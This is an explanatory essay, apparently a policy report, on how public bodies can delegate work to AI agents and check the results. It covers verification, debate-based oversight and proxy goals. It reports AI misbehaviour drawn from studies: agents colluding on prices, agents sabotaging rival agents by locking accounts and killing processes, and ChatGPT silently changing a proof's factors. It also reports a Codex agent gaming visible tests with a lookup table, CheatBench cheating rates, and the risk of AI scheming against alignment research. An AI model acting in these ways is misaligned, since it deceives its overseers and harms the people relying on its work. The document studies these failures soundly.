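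Few public projects have such a program. In a forecast of housing need, a wrong assumption about migration may look as reasonable as a correct one, and the error will carry into every later figure. A second agent can review each step, but if it runs on the same model, it may share the first agent's blind spot and catch fewer errors than an independent reviewer would. Errors matter less in some work than in a proof. If an agent is sorting 50,000 survey answers by topic, a few hundred scattered mistakes will barely change the totals. Frequent checks matter most where each step builds on the one before.

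### How long a task agents can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures an agent's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the agent completes with 50% probability. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, researchers estimate how long a human expert takes on each task, then fit a curve for each agent that predicts its chance of success from that time. The time horizon is where the curve crosses 50%.

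METR published its latest results in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). Faisal writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

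The week is how long a person would need, and an agent may take much less time. A 50% success rate is also too low for most work that others rely on. If errors arrive at a constant rate, as in the calculation above, an agent with a 40-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 13 hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about 35 minutes. These figures come from a simple model, not METR's measurements, but they show how much the length of task an agent can handle depends on the reliability required.

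The trend in AI time horizons is better established than their exact lengths. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid METR's calculation while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people whose times METR used were unusually fast or slow. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking them 30 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

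Agents do worse on work with no clear test of success. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The research organisation Epoch AI tested six models, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities, on tasks from its own daily work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

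*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style estimates of the length of tasks agents can complete with data OpenAI and Google published on their internal work. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam inferred the estimates from a general capabilities index, so the ratios are rough, but the method alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. A council should not assume that an agent able to do a week of well-specified programming can also do a week of policy analysis.

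A team of agents can complete a much longer project than any member could alone if it can split the work into short, checkable pieces. The Fermat agents wrote about six billion tokens in 11 days, or about 200,000 for each theorem in the final proof, and no agent had to keep track of the whole argument.

### Separable and dependent work

In August 2026 Anthropic published a series of experiments on how agents work together. In one, 45 agents used a shared forum while looking for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. For comparison, other agents searched assigned parts of the code without communicating.

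With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the cooperating agents found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, or about ten per million. The independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million, or about three per million. But roughly half of the 266 were in parts of the code that the independent agents had not been told to search. Without those, the team found about five per million, which Anthropic considers comparable to the independent agents' rate. The two groups found only 12 of the same flaws. The team had built its own tools, and its members had specialised in different types of flaw, so cooperation was useful mainly for finding flaws that a fixed division of labour missed.

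The agents did much worse when their work had to fit together. Anthropic asked teams of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours. With 80 agents, two older models submitted 876 and 980 changes to the shared code but merged few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Some newer models merged most of their changes by keeping to their own files and hardly collaborating. Only Claude Sonnet 5 both shared files and merged most of its changes. Every team's game was bad, and appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference.

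Teams of agents can also choose badly when information is divided among them. In tests, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts known to all four favoured the worse option, but each agent also had facts the others lacked, and together these favoured the better one. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 voted for the better option about 85% of the time, and groups running other models only 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Human committees have the same weakness because they tend to discuss what everyone already knows. If the evidence fits into one agent's context window, it is safer to put it there than to divide it among agents and have them vote.

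*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about tasks where each step depends on the last. It compared 180 set-ups on four sets of tasks, giving each the same budget. Extra agents helped only on tasks that could be split up, and could make results much worse on tasks with dependent steps. The paper's formula for predicting which arrangement works best explained about half of the variation in results, so an organisation would still need to test a team on its own problem.

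Agents built on the same model also tend to make the same choices. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate copies of the project the same name. In another experiment, agents shared a computer system with limited capacity, and each began submitting requests many times a second. In one run they submitted 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117. People would probably have varied more in how they tried to get ahead, and some would have waited.

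### Agents with different principals

The teams above worked for one principal. Agents working for competing or uncoordinated principals create other problems, even when each follows its instructions. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same product at the same wholesale price, and told each to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round, whereas in theory sellers in this position undercut one another until the price is close to cost. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching the public listings.

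Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had found the same tendency in independent experiments. Their pricing agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level without being told to collude, partly to avoid starting a price war. Small changes in the wording of the instructions substantially affected prices. The results extended to auctions, so a public body that buys through competitive bidding could overpay when its suppliers all use agents. This could happen without the suppliers exchanging any messages that an investigator could find.

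In another experiment, three agents had to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, and none knew about the others at first. They soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began sabotaging one another, for example by locking accounts and killing competing processes. Most runs with older models ended by force or never settled, while 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In some of those truces, the agents held a contest between the three versions, and the losers gave up on what their own users had asked for. A city whose transport and housing departments give agents conflicting instructions would do better to settle the conflict before the agents start.

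### Searching and sorting large bodies of data

Searching data is often easy to split among agents, because each can examine its own batch of records without waiting for the others. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had spent 21 hours searching DNA databases and had found a previously unknown enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted to edit genes. The search took about 20,000 agent-hours, which is about as many hours as one person works in ten years.

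Another scientist soon disputed the credit. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not accuse anyone of deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic replied that it does not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists cannot see them, according to *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) in the New York Times.

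The dispute affects how we judge what agents can do, as well as who gets the credit. A search that starts from a good hint has far fewer possibilities to examine than one that starts from nothing, and we can't tell which kind it was from the number of agents and hours. A log of the instructions people gave, with times, would help settle such questions. In early October the function of the enzymes was still unknown, so the search had produced something to investigate but not yet a tool.

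The British government built a tool called Consult to sort replies to public consultations. A language model reads the replies and proposes a list of themes, officials edit the list, and the model then assigns each reply to the themes that fit. This is a fixed sequence of steps rather than a team of agents, but it divides the work in the same way, since the model can sort each reply independently of the others. The Scottish Government was the first to use Consult on a live consultation, in 2025, for more than 2,000 replies about regulating cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers.

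Later that year the British government reported that Consult had sorted more than 50,000 replies to a review of the water industry in about two hours, at a cost of £240. Experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. That is less than two seconds per reply, so they can only have checked a sample or the overall pattern. This may be enough for counting how many people raised a common complaint, but it could miss the one reply that points out a legal error or a danger nobody else has noticed, because a theme with a single reply is easy to lose in a summary.

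The largest public plan for this kind of research is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The order directs the US Department of Energy to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers, federal scientific data and AI agents on one platform. It gave the department 270 days, until August 2026, to demonstrate a first version on at least one national problem. The department signed agreements with 24 organisations in December 2025, including the leading AI companies, and published a list of 26 scientific and technical challenges in February 2026. It hopes to double the productivity of American research within a decade. Findings that laboratories have confirmed by experiment would be evidence of progress toward that goal, while the agreements and the list are only preparation. The order also directs the department to review its robotic laboratories,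 which could run some of those experiments.

### Testing and repair as the bottleneck

Speeding up one stage of a project can save no more time than that stage took. Suppose a study takes four months of analysis and eight months of laboratory work. If agents make the analysis ten times faster, the study still takes 8.4 months. If they also suggest ten times as many ideas to test, the laboratory falls behind.

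Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain, who reported that AI saves them an average of nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. The researchers conclude that the bottleneck is moving to later stages of research, such as testing and checking. Google and Google DeepMind, which sell AI, carried out the study with a research group at MIT, and the hours saved are the scientists' own estimates. The growing backlog is harder to dismiss as promotion. It could partly reflect better ideas as well as more of them, but ideas are of little use until they are tested.

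Software security has the same problem on a larger scale. In November 2026, the French technology site Clubic reported that more than 100,000 flaws had been recorded that year by the middle of the month, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. In Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI, VulnCheck also counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). On those figures, maintainers have fixed about one in 23.

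Maintainers don't need to repair all of the rest urgently, because some are recent reports and attackers exploit only about 1.4% of recorded flaws. But working out which ones are urgent also takes time. A company with enough staff can keep up better. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026 alone, more than in any previous full year, as Krebs on Security reported in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). Many open-source projects have only a few maintainers, who did not ask for the search and have no budget for the repairs.

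Even the Fermat proof left people with work of this kind. The agents' code is more than five times the size of Mathlib, the main shared library of computer-checked mathematics, and Anthropic says the code is not yet in a form that Mathlib would accept. Other mathematicians can already build on the proof, but someone will have to tidy and shorten it before it can be added to the library. A public body that plans to use a team of agents should therefore budget for people to test, repair and maintain what the agents produce, and may need to request no more than those people can handle.

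## Checking answers that people could not have produced

Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes most people a while, but they can quickly confirm that 83 × 97 works. Handing a problem to an AI agent is much safer when the answer is this easy to check. Verifiability is how easily and reliably someone can check a finished answer. In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero put mathematical proofs at the high end, where whoever delegates the task can use the work of an agent they don't trust. Open-ended research is at the low end, where they need either a trusted agent or a lot of expensive human oversight.

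An answer is easy to check when it comes with short evidence that it works. For example, people can check that a bus timetable follows all the rules by looking at the timetable itself. It is harder to check that no better timetable exists or that a program never crashes, because these claims cover every possible timetable or input. There are too many cases to check one by one, so people need an argument that covers them all at once, and sometimes nobody has one.

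The strongest check is a formal proof, because it covers every case in its statement. Tests and simulations cover only the cases someone ran, and a simulation may also rest on a wrong model. A real-world trial avoids the risk of a wrong model, but it usually covers one place for a short time, and its failures affect real people. Expert opinion is the weakest check, because experts can share a blind spot or be won over by a well-written argument. It can still be very good when experts look hard enough. Anthropic recounts that two months into the checking of Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, announced in June 1993, a reviewer's question exposed a critical gap that took Wiles a year to repair.

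These checks are ranked by how much passing them rules out, but a weaker check can still catch an error that a stronger one misses. Driving Boston's bus routes for a week would have revealed that the driving times in the model were too short, which no proof about the routes could have shown.

### Feasible plans and nearly best plans

Suppose an agent gives a school district a plan that uses 100 buses. A simple program can check that the plan is feasible by confirming that every pupil has a seat, no bus is in two places at once, and every bus arrives before the bell. The work of checking grows with the length of the plan, regardless of how many other plans were possible. The district does not need to know how the agent found the plan.

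The plan might still waste money. To show that it is nearly the best, someone has to supply a lower bound, a number of buses that no plan can go below. Suppose 4,800 pupils live at least ten minutes' drive from schools where buses may unload only between 8:20 and 8:25. All of these pupils must then be on board at 8:17, whatever the routes. If each bus has 50 seats, every plan needs at least 96 buses. So even if nobody has found the best plan, the district knows that the agent's plan, which uses 100 buses, is at most four buses, or about 4%, above the minimum.

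Most bounds come from relaxing the problem, which means dropping some of its rules and solving the easier version exactly. With fewer rules more plans are allowed, so the best plan for the easier version can't need more buses than the best real one. A common relaxation permits fractions of a bus. If all the costs and rules are also simple sums, the result is a linear programme, which computers can solve at large scale. Write it as choosing a list of quantities x ≥ 0 to minimise the cost c·x, subject to the rules Ax ≥ b. Now suppose someone offers a list of weights y ≥ 0, one per rule, with yA ≤ c. Then every permitted x satisfies

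c·x ≥ yAx ≥ y·b,

so no plan can cost less than y·b. Checking this takes only multiplication and addition, and it makes no difference where the weights came from. An agent that nobody trusts could supply both the plan and the bound.

A weak bound can't show whether a plan is optimal. If the best available bound were 80 buses, the 100-bus plan might use 25% too many or might already be optimal. Closing that gap can take far longer than finding the plan did, because buses come in whole numbers. The method that set Boston's start times came with no such bound for the whole city. Any bound also depends on the model's assumptions. If the real buses had 60 seats, the bound would fall to 80.

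### What a proof guarantees

In a proof assistant such as Lean, which the Fermat agents used, a small program checks each step of a proof. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argues that this makes writing proofs one of the best uses of language models. Because the checker rejects invalid proofs, people can ignore the millions of lines of proof as long as they trust the checker and understand the statement being proved.

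The statement needs careful checking because a slightly different one can be much easier to prove. If someone added the condition that c is smaller than a, Fermat's Last Theorem would become trivial, since cⁿ would always be less than aⁿ + bⁿ. Lean would accept the proof, and the change would be hard to find in 13 million lines of code. Anthropic therefore used a separate program, called a comparator, which confirmed that the agents had proved the theorem as stated in Mathlib, the shared library. The proof also relies only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the agents had not added an extra assumption.

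Even with the right statement, a checked proof may not support the explanation that people read. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof, both as a paper and in Lean, that solutions of the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can become infinite in a finite time. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the two versions in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* and found differences. One lemma in OpenAI's paper controls a function's first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest results in the Lean code are weaker because they need m + 5, and they use a different infinite series. Elsewhere, both an estimate and the argument for it differ.

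In a small experiment, Bastounis and colleagues gave ChatGPT a flawed proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The claim is true, but the proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. When they asked for the same argument in Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and returned a valid proof. A user who saw only that Lean had accepted the proof could easily conclude that the original argument was sound.

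None of this casts doubt on the Navier-Stokes theorem, and Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that OpenAI's paper is wrong. But a mathematician who wants to reuse a lemma from the paper has to check it separately. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no general procedure can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, a problem they show to be harder than predicting whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. That result concerns the worst case, and people can still compare a particular paper with its code, as the researchers did here. A public body that receives a checked calculation with a written summary should compare the two, since officials will act on the summary.

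### Verified software

Programmers usually look for crashes by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of random or deliberately odd inputs. Fuzzing finds many bugs but can't show that none are left, because there are too many possible inputs to try them all. The number of possible 64-megabyte inputs has more than 150 million digits.

In October 2026 Anthropic and a partner company, Theorem, announced that Claude had turned such tests into proofs for 123 open-source software libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that such work has historically taken experts years. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the project took a few weeks. It covered 239 entry points, the places where a fuzz test feeds data into a library. For each one,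 Claude proved that the compiled test program would finish normally, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check, on any input under 64 megabytes. The proof assistant Rocq checked the proofs. Claude also found and patched bugs during the project.

The guarantee applies only to programs that do one thing at a time, running on a simplified model of Linux and a RISC-V processor with a fixed amount of memory. It does not cover other entry points to the same libraries, and a program that never crashes can still give wrong answers. Most servers and desktop computers use x86 processors, which are harder to model. A week later the security firm Zellic announced a checked proof covering a whole x86 program running under Linux, which it believes is the first of its kind (Leip, 2026, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*). The restriction to RISC-V may therefore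 not last long.

Errors can also survive in code that a proof doesn't cover. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes fuzzed a verified version of zlib, a compression library, and found a memory error in the Lean runtime, the software that verified programs run on. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* reports that over a decade of work on cryptographic software, large verified components stayed free of bugs, while bugs kept appearing in the unverified code that connected them to the rest of the software.

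The specification can be wrong too. Symbolic Software, which is in a dispute with Cryspen, reports in its *Cryspen Series* (2026) that a formal specification in Cryspen's library had, since August 2024, computed a different function from the official encryption standard it was meant to represent. Nobody noticed because the project had assumed the proof connecting the code to the specification instead of completing it. Completing the proof would have exposed the mismatch, but if the code had contained the same mistake, the proof would have succeeded. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) conclude in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifying and modelling what the software should do. Their company sells verification services, but the cases above support their conclusion.

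### Contract-first decomposition

Few tasks come with a checkable statement. Tomašev and colleagues propose that an agent or person who delegates a task should hand over only pieces whose results can be verified precisely. If a piece is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the delegator keeps splitting it until each part can be checked with an available method, such as a formal proof or an automatic test. They call this "contract-first decomposition" because the delegator decides how to verify a piece before anyone starts on it. Some pieces go to people instead of agents.

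A council could split its bus redesign among three agents so that each part can be checked. One agent estimates travel times, which the council checks against records from last month's buses. Another designs routes, which a program checks for feasibility and compares with a lower bound. A third calculates the cost, which an accountant can audit. These checks catch errors before other work builds on them.

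The pieces also have to work together, and the method is weakest at checking this. In the Fermat project, Lean checked that the lemmas together implied the theorem, but no program checks that accurate travel times, feasible routes and a correct budget make a good bus network. Each school's routes might meet their contract while the buses finish too late to serve a second school, a constraint Boston's planners had to take into account. People could add a contract for that interaction once they knew about it, but not for interactions nobody has thought of.

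Dividing some tasks defeats their purpose. A report on whether to close a hospital needs a consistent view of what the hospital is for, and a set of separately verified paragraphs may not contain one. Delegators will also be tempted to leave out whatever they can't test. They might include ambulance times but omit the effect on a town's confidence that help is nearby. Tomašev and colleagues accept that the whole procedure, including checking, can cost more than a small, low-risk task is worth. Their framework is a proposal, and they offer no experiments showing how often real work can be divided into parts that can be checked separately.

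### Debate before a weaker judge

Scalable oversight means methods that help people judge AI work they could not evaluate unaided. One of the best-known is debate, proposed in *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018). Two AI systems answer a question and take turns making short statements, and then a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. The proposal rests on the claim that in such a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

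A debate can be short even when the full argument is enormous. Suppose two AI systems, Alice and Bob, disagree about how many primes are below 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion), and the judge can't count them. Alice states the total and how many of the primes are in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is also wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, Bob again picks the part with the false count, and after 40 rounds they are arguing about whether a single number is prime. The judge checks that number and some additions. If Alice told the truth at the start, Bob can't win.

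Irving and colleagues generalise this using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. They replace the human with a judge that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its working time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. When shown a single answer with its evidence, this judge can handle problems in the class NP, where solutions are quick to check. With two perfect debaters and a polynomial number of rounds, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if solving them takes exponentially long. PSPACE includes perfect play in board games with a limit on the number of moves, and computer scientists believe it is far larger than NP.

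Perfect debaters do not exist, and Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy. In their small experiment, a program had to identify a handwritten digit from only six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9% of the time when two debating agents chose which pixels to reveal. The original theory also assumed that an honest debater could do exponentially long calculations. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives rules under which an honest debater can win with only polynomial work, even against an opponent who does exponentially more.

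### Obfuscated arguments

Bob won the argument about primes because he could tell which half of the count was wrong. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described the problem of obfuscated arguments, in which a debater can't locate the error. Suppose Alice argues in 1,000 steps that a new tunnel design is safe. Her conclusion is false, and one of the steps contains a subtle error. Bob has good reason to think the conclusion is false but doesn't know where the error is, and Alice may not know either. If the judge picks a step to examine, it will almost certainly be sound. Bob can insist that there is a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater could say the same about a correct argument.

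Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a partial solution in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One AI system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. Another, the estimator, says how likely each smaller claim is to be true, without having to find the flaw. The prover then picks an estimate and argues that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that point. In the tunnel example, the estimator could give each step a 99.9% chance of being right, which leaves the whole argument with only about a 37% chance if errors are independent. A prover that doesn't know where the error is can't show that any of these estimates is wrong.

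The guarantee holds only if the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the estimates do not change the conclusion much. The tunnel argument is far from stable. Changing the estimate for each step from 99.9% to 99.99% raises the argument's chance of being right from 37% to 90%, and a debate is unlikely to establish which estimate is correct. An honest prover would need a different argument, such as one based on several independent lines of evidence, whose conclusion would hold even if any one of them were slightly off. This is a serious restriction, because many correct conclusions in mathematics and engineering depend on long chains of steps.

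### Debate with human judges

Human judges have done well in some experiments. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had language models debate questions about stories that the judges had not read. People chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. The debaters could quote the story, and the judges could see which quotations were genuine, so they did not have to check that part of each argument themselves.

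*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, October 2026) reports a less encouraging experiment. In it, 369 people read debates about detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one AI system accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. In most debates, one side used a manipulative style, such as padding or needless jargon. This moved verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether that side was right or wrong.

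Speaking order mattered even more. People were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. Overall, they did little better than chance, since there were only two suspects. Only 30% of participants correctly identified which side used the manipulative style. Those who did chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else, so noticing the manipulation may help.

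The study's design probably made debate look worse than it is. Liu and colleagues rewrote only the manipulative side's speeches and left the opponent's as they were, so nobody in the debate pointed out the trick. They also kept only manipulations that had changed the verdict of at least one of six language models. But they wrote the manipulations by instruction, and a system rewarded for winning thousands of debates might discover more effective ones. Designers could let the opponent respond, vary who speaks first and give judges a checklist. Participants whose explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, against 46% for others who gave explanations, though they may just have been more careful readers.

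### Public policy and scored forecasts

Public policy has few of the features that make answers easy to check. When San Francisco changed its school start times, the savings on buses appeared quickly in the budget, but any effect on teenagers' health or exam results would take years to appear. By then other things will have changed too, and no one can observe what would have happened in the city under the old times. People may also disagree about whether to judge such a change by the money it saves or by how families rate it.

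A city can estimate what would have happened without a policy by running a trial that introduces it in some randomly chosen places before others. This works well for a reading programme but badly for school start times, because schools share buses and changing half the timetable disrupts the other half. Where no trial is possible, the city must rely mainly on the adviser's track record, which it can build by scoring the adviser's forecasts.

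Before acting on an agent's plan, a council can ask it for the probabilities of events that will soon be settled. Will more than 5% of buses arrive late in October? Will the number of passengers on the new route pass 2,000 a day by Christmas? The Brier score measures such a forecast by the squared difference between the probability and what happened, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and lower is better. Always answering 50% scores 0.25. If the real chance is q and the forecaster reports p, the expected score is

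q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²,

which is lowest when p = q. A forecaster who wants a good score therefore gains nothing by exaggerating or hedging.

By 2025, AI systems had become good at forecasting but were still behind the best people. That October, the Forecasting Research Institute reported results from ForecastBench, its continuously updated test on questions about future events. Superforecasters, people chosen for an exceptional forecasting record, scored 0.081 after adjusting for question difficulty, and the best language model scored 0.101 (lower is better). Someone who gave a 72% probability to everything that later happened would score about 0.08, and someone who gave 68% would score about 0.10. The institute projected that models would catch up in late 2026 if the trend continued. Models have improved a great deal since October 2025, so the gap reported then is a poor guide to the present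 one.

Records like this need many forecasts. If an agent gives each of its forecasts an 80% chance, 14 out of 20 coming true could easily be bad luck, but 350 out of 500 means it is overconfident. Skill on questions that close within months may also not carry over to predicting a policy's effects after ten years. And forecasts for plans the council rejects never get a score, although the council's choice depends on comparing the plans. Scored forecasts can therefore show that an agent understands how the bus system behaves, which is a reason to listen to its advice, but they don't test the advice itself.

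### Handing alignment research to AI

Alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. As systems grow more capable, human researchers may be too few and too slow to keep up, so many people in the field expect to hand much of the work to AI. This work may be the hardest kind to check, since a mistake could lead people to trust an untrustworthy system, possibly the same one that is doing the research.

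In *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says he thinks the plan has a real chance of working and is worth pursuing, but sees two main ways it could fail. People may be unable to tell good research from bad, or the AI systems may scheme, deliberately undermining the research while appearing to cooperate. Carlsmith expects evaluation to be easier for empirical work, where researchers can run and repeat experiments, than for conceptual work, such as arguing about how a system far more capable than today's would behave. One hope is to automate empirical work first and use the results to help with conceptual work.

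The empirical part has usable checks. Researchers can train a model to have a hidden fault, ask an AI system to find the fault without telling it what to look for, and compare its answer with what they planted. Much of the conceptual part has no similar check. A method for controlling very capable systems might work on every model available today and fail on the first one able to get around it. Using the method on that model would test it, but people would learn the result too late.

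Critics of such plans doubt that people would notice bad work even if no system were scheming. The alignment researcher John Wentworth argued in *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025) that the more likely failure is "slop", meaning research that looks good to the people in charge but is wrong in ways they don't see. Monitoring for sabotage would not help, because the AI systems would not be hiding anything. The objection is strong for conceptual research, where experienced people already disagree about which work is good, but weaker for experiments, which a second team can repeat. Carlsmith's plan depends on how far experimental progress can make arguments about future systems easier to judge, and so far there is little evidence either way.

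Debate might help with both failures. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) sets out what people would have to show before relying on an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by producing false results. They would have to show that the system has become good at debate, that being good at debate means it is mostly honest, that it will stay honest in use, and that the setting can tolerate some errors. Obfuscated arguments and the experiment with detective stories both give reason to doubt the second condition. Buhl presents the case as a sketch with open problems. Errors are easier to tolerate when the system proposes experiments that people can repeat than when it advises a company that its next model is safe to release.

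## Stating the goal

Every check on a council's bus plan compares the plan with a written goal. If the goal leaves out something people care about, a plan can pass every check and still make them worse off. Agents usually work towards a proxy objective, a measurable goal that stands in for what people want. A council might tell an agent to minimise the average journey time. The agent could lower the average by cutting a slow, winding route that takes a few dozen residents to the hospital, because people who stop travelling are no longer counted.

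### A model of incomplete goals

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out when such an omission does serious harm. In its model, a person cares about several things. For a video site, these might be advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the variety of videos and the well-being of the community. The person always prefers more of each, but each draws on limited resources. Each also has a minimum level. The person gives the system a proxy that counts only some of these things, and the system increases the proxy step by step until it is as close to the maximum as it can get.

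If this process converges, every good that the proxy omits ends at its minimum. If an omitted good were still above its minimum, the system could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase a good that the proxy counts. That would raise the proxy, so the process would not yet have converged.

A high floor might be tolerable. In the model, unlimited harm requires two further conditions. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must eventually become impossible or undesirable, which is usually true when each extra unit of a good is worth less than the last. (Formally, for every level of utility u, the set of feasible states worth at least u must be compact.) Second, the floor of some omitted good must be low enough. If both conditions hold, optimising any incomplete proxy will eventually bring the person's utility down to any given level, however low.

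This argument depends heavily on the assumption that goods compete for resources. But retiming a city's traffic lights could make buses both faster and more punctual, so an agent told only to increase speed would also improve punctuality by accident, at least until it ran out of easy changes that improve both.

### Goodhart's law in a small case

Suppose we divide nine units among three goods, and the true value is the sum of the square roots of the three amounts. An equal split is best and gives a value of 3√3, or about 5.20. Now suppose the proxy includes only the first two goods, and the third starts with seven of the nine units.

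| First good | Second good | Third good | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 2.00 | 4.65 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.46 | 5.20 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 4.00 | 5.00 |
| 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 | 4.24 | 4.24 |

At first the proxy and the true value rise together, because the third good has units to spare. Anyone looking at the results at this stage would conclude that the proxy worked. After the equal split, the proxy keeps rising while the true value falls, and the true value ends lower than it began. Most of the loss comes at the end. Taking the first of the third good's last three units lowers the true value by 0.04, the second by 0.16 and the third by 0.76.

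This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people use it as a target. The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975. The loss in the example is limited because the third good can't fall below zero, but debt or pollution can keep getting worse for much longer.

A proxy can also fail by giving a little credit for the wrong thing. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), a system earns its full reward for reaching a final goal and one-twentieth as much for being at an intermediate stage. After reaching the final goal, it has to wait a very long time before it can earn anything again, so it scores best by staying at the intermediate stage forever. The example was built to produce this result, so it shows that a small error in the reward can cause failure,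 but not how often that happens.

### The compiler that looked up its answers

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 programming tasks. Each had visible tests, which the agent could run as it worked, and hidden tests that combined the same features. One task was to write a C compiler. OpenAI's Codex agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the correct outputs in a 2,900-line table, and wrote a program that looked them up. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The software that chose between versions used the visible score, so it kept the lookup table.

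Deliberate tricks like this were rare. More often, agents wrote features that worked separately but failed when combined. One database, for example, passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Stronger models had smaller gaps between their visible and hidden test scores, but even the strongest had some gap.

Newer agents still take such shortcuts. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine agents difficult tasks with planted opportunities to cheat, such as a file containing another candidate's answer. Average cheating rates ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. These rates do not apply to ordinary work, where there may be no answer file to find. A low rate shows only that an agent rarely took the planted opportunities.

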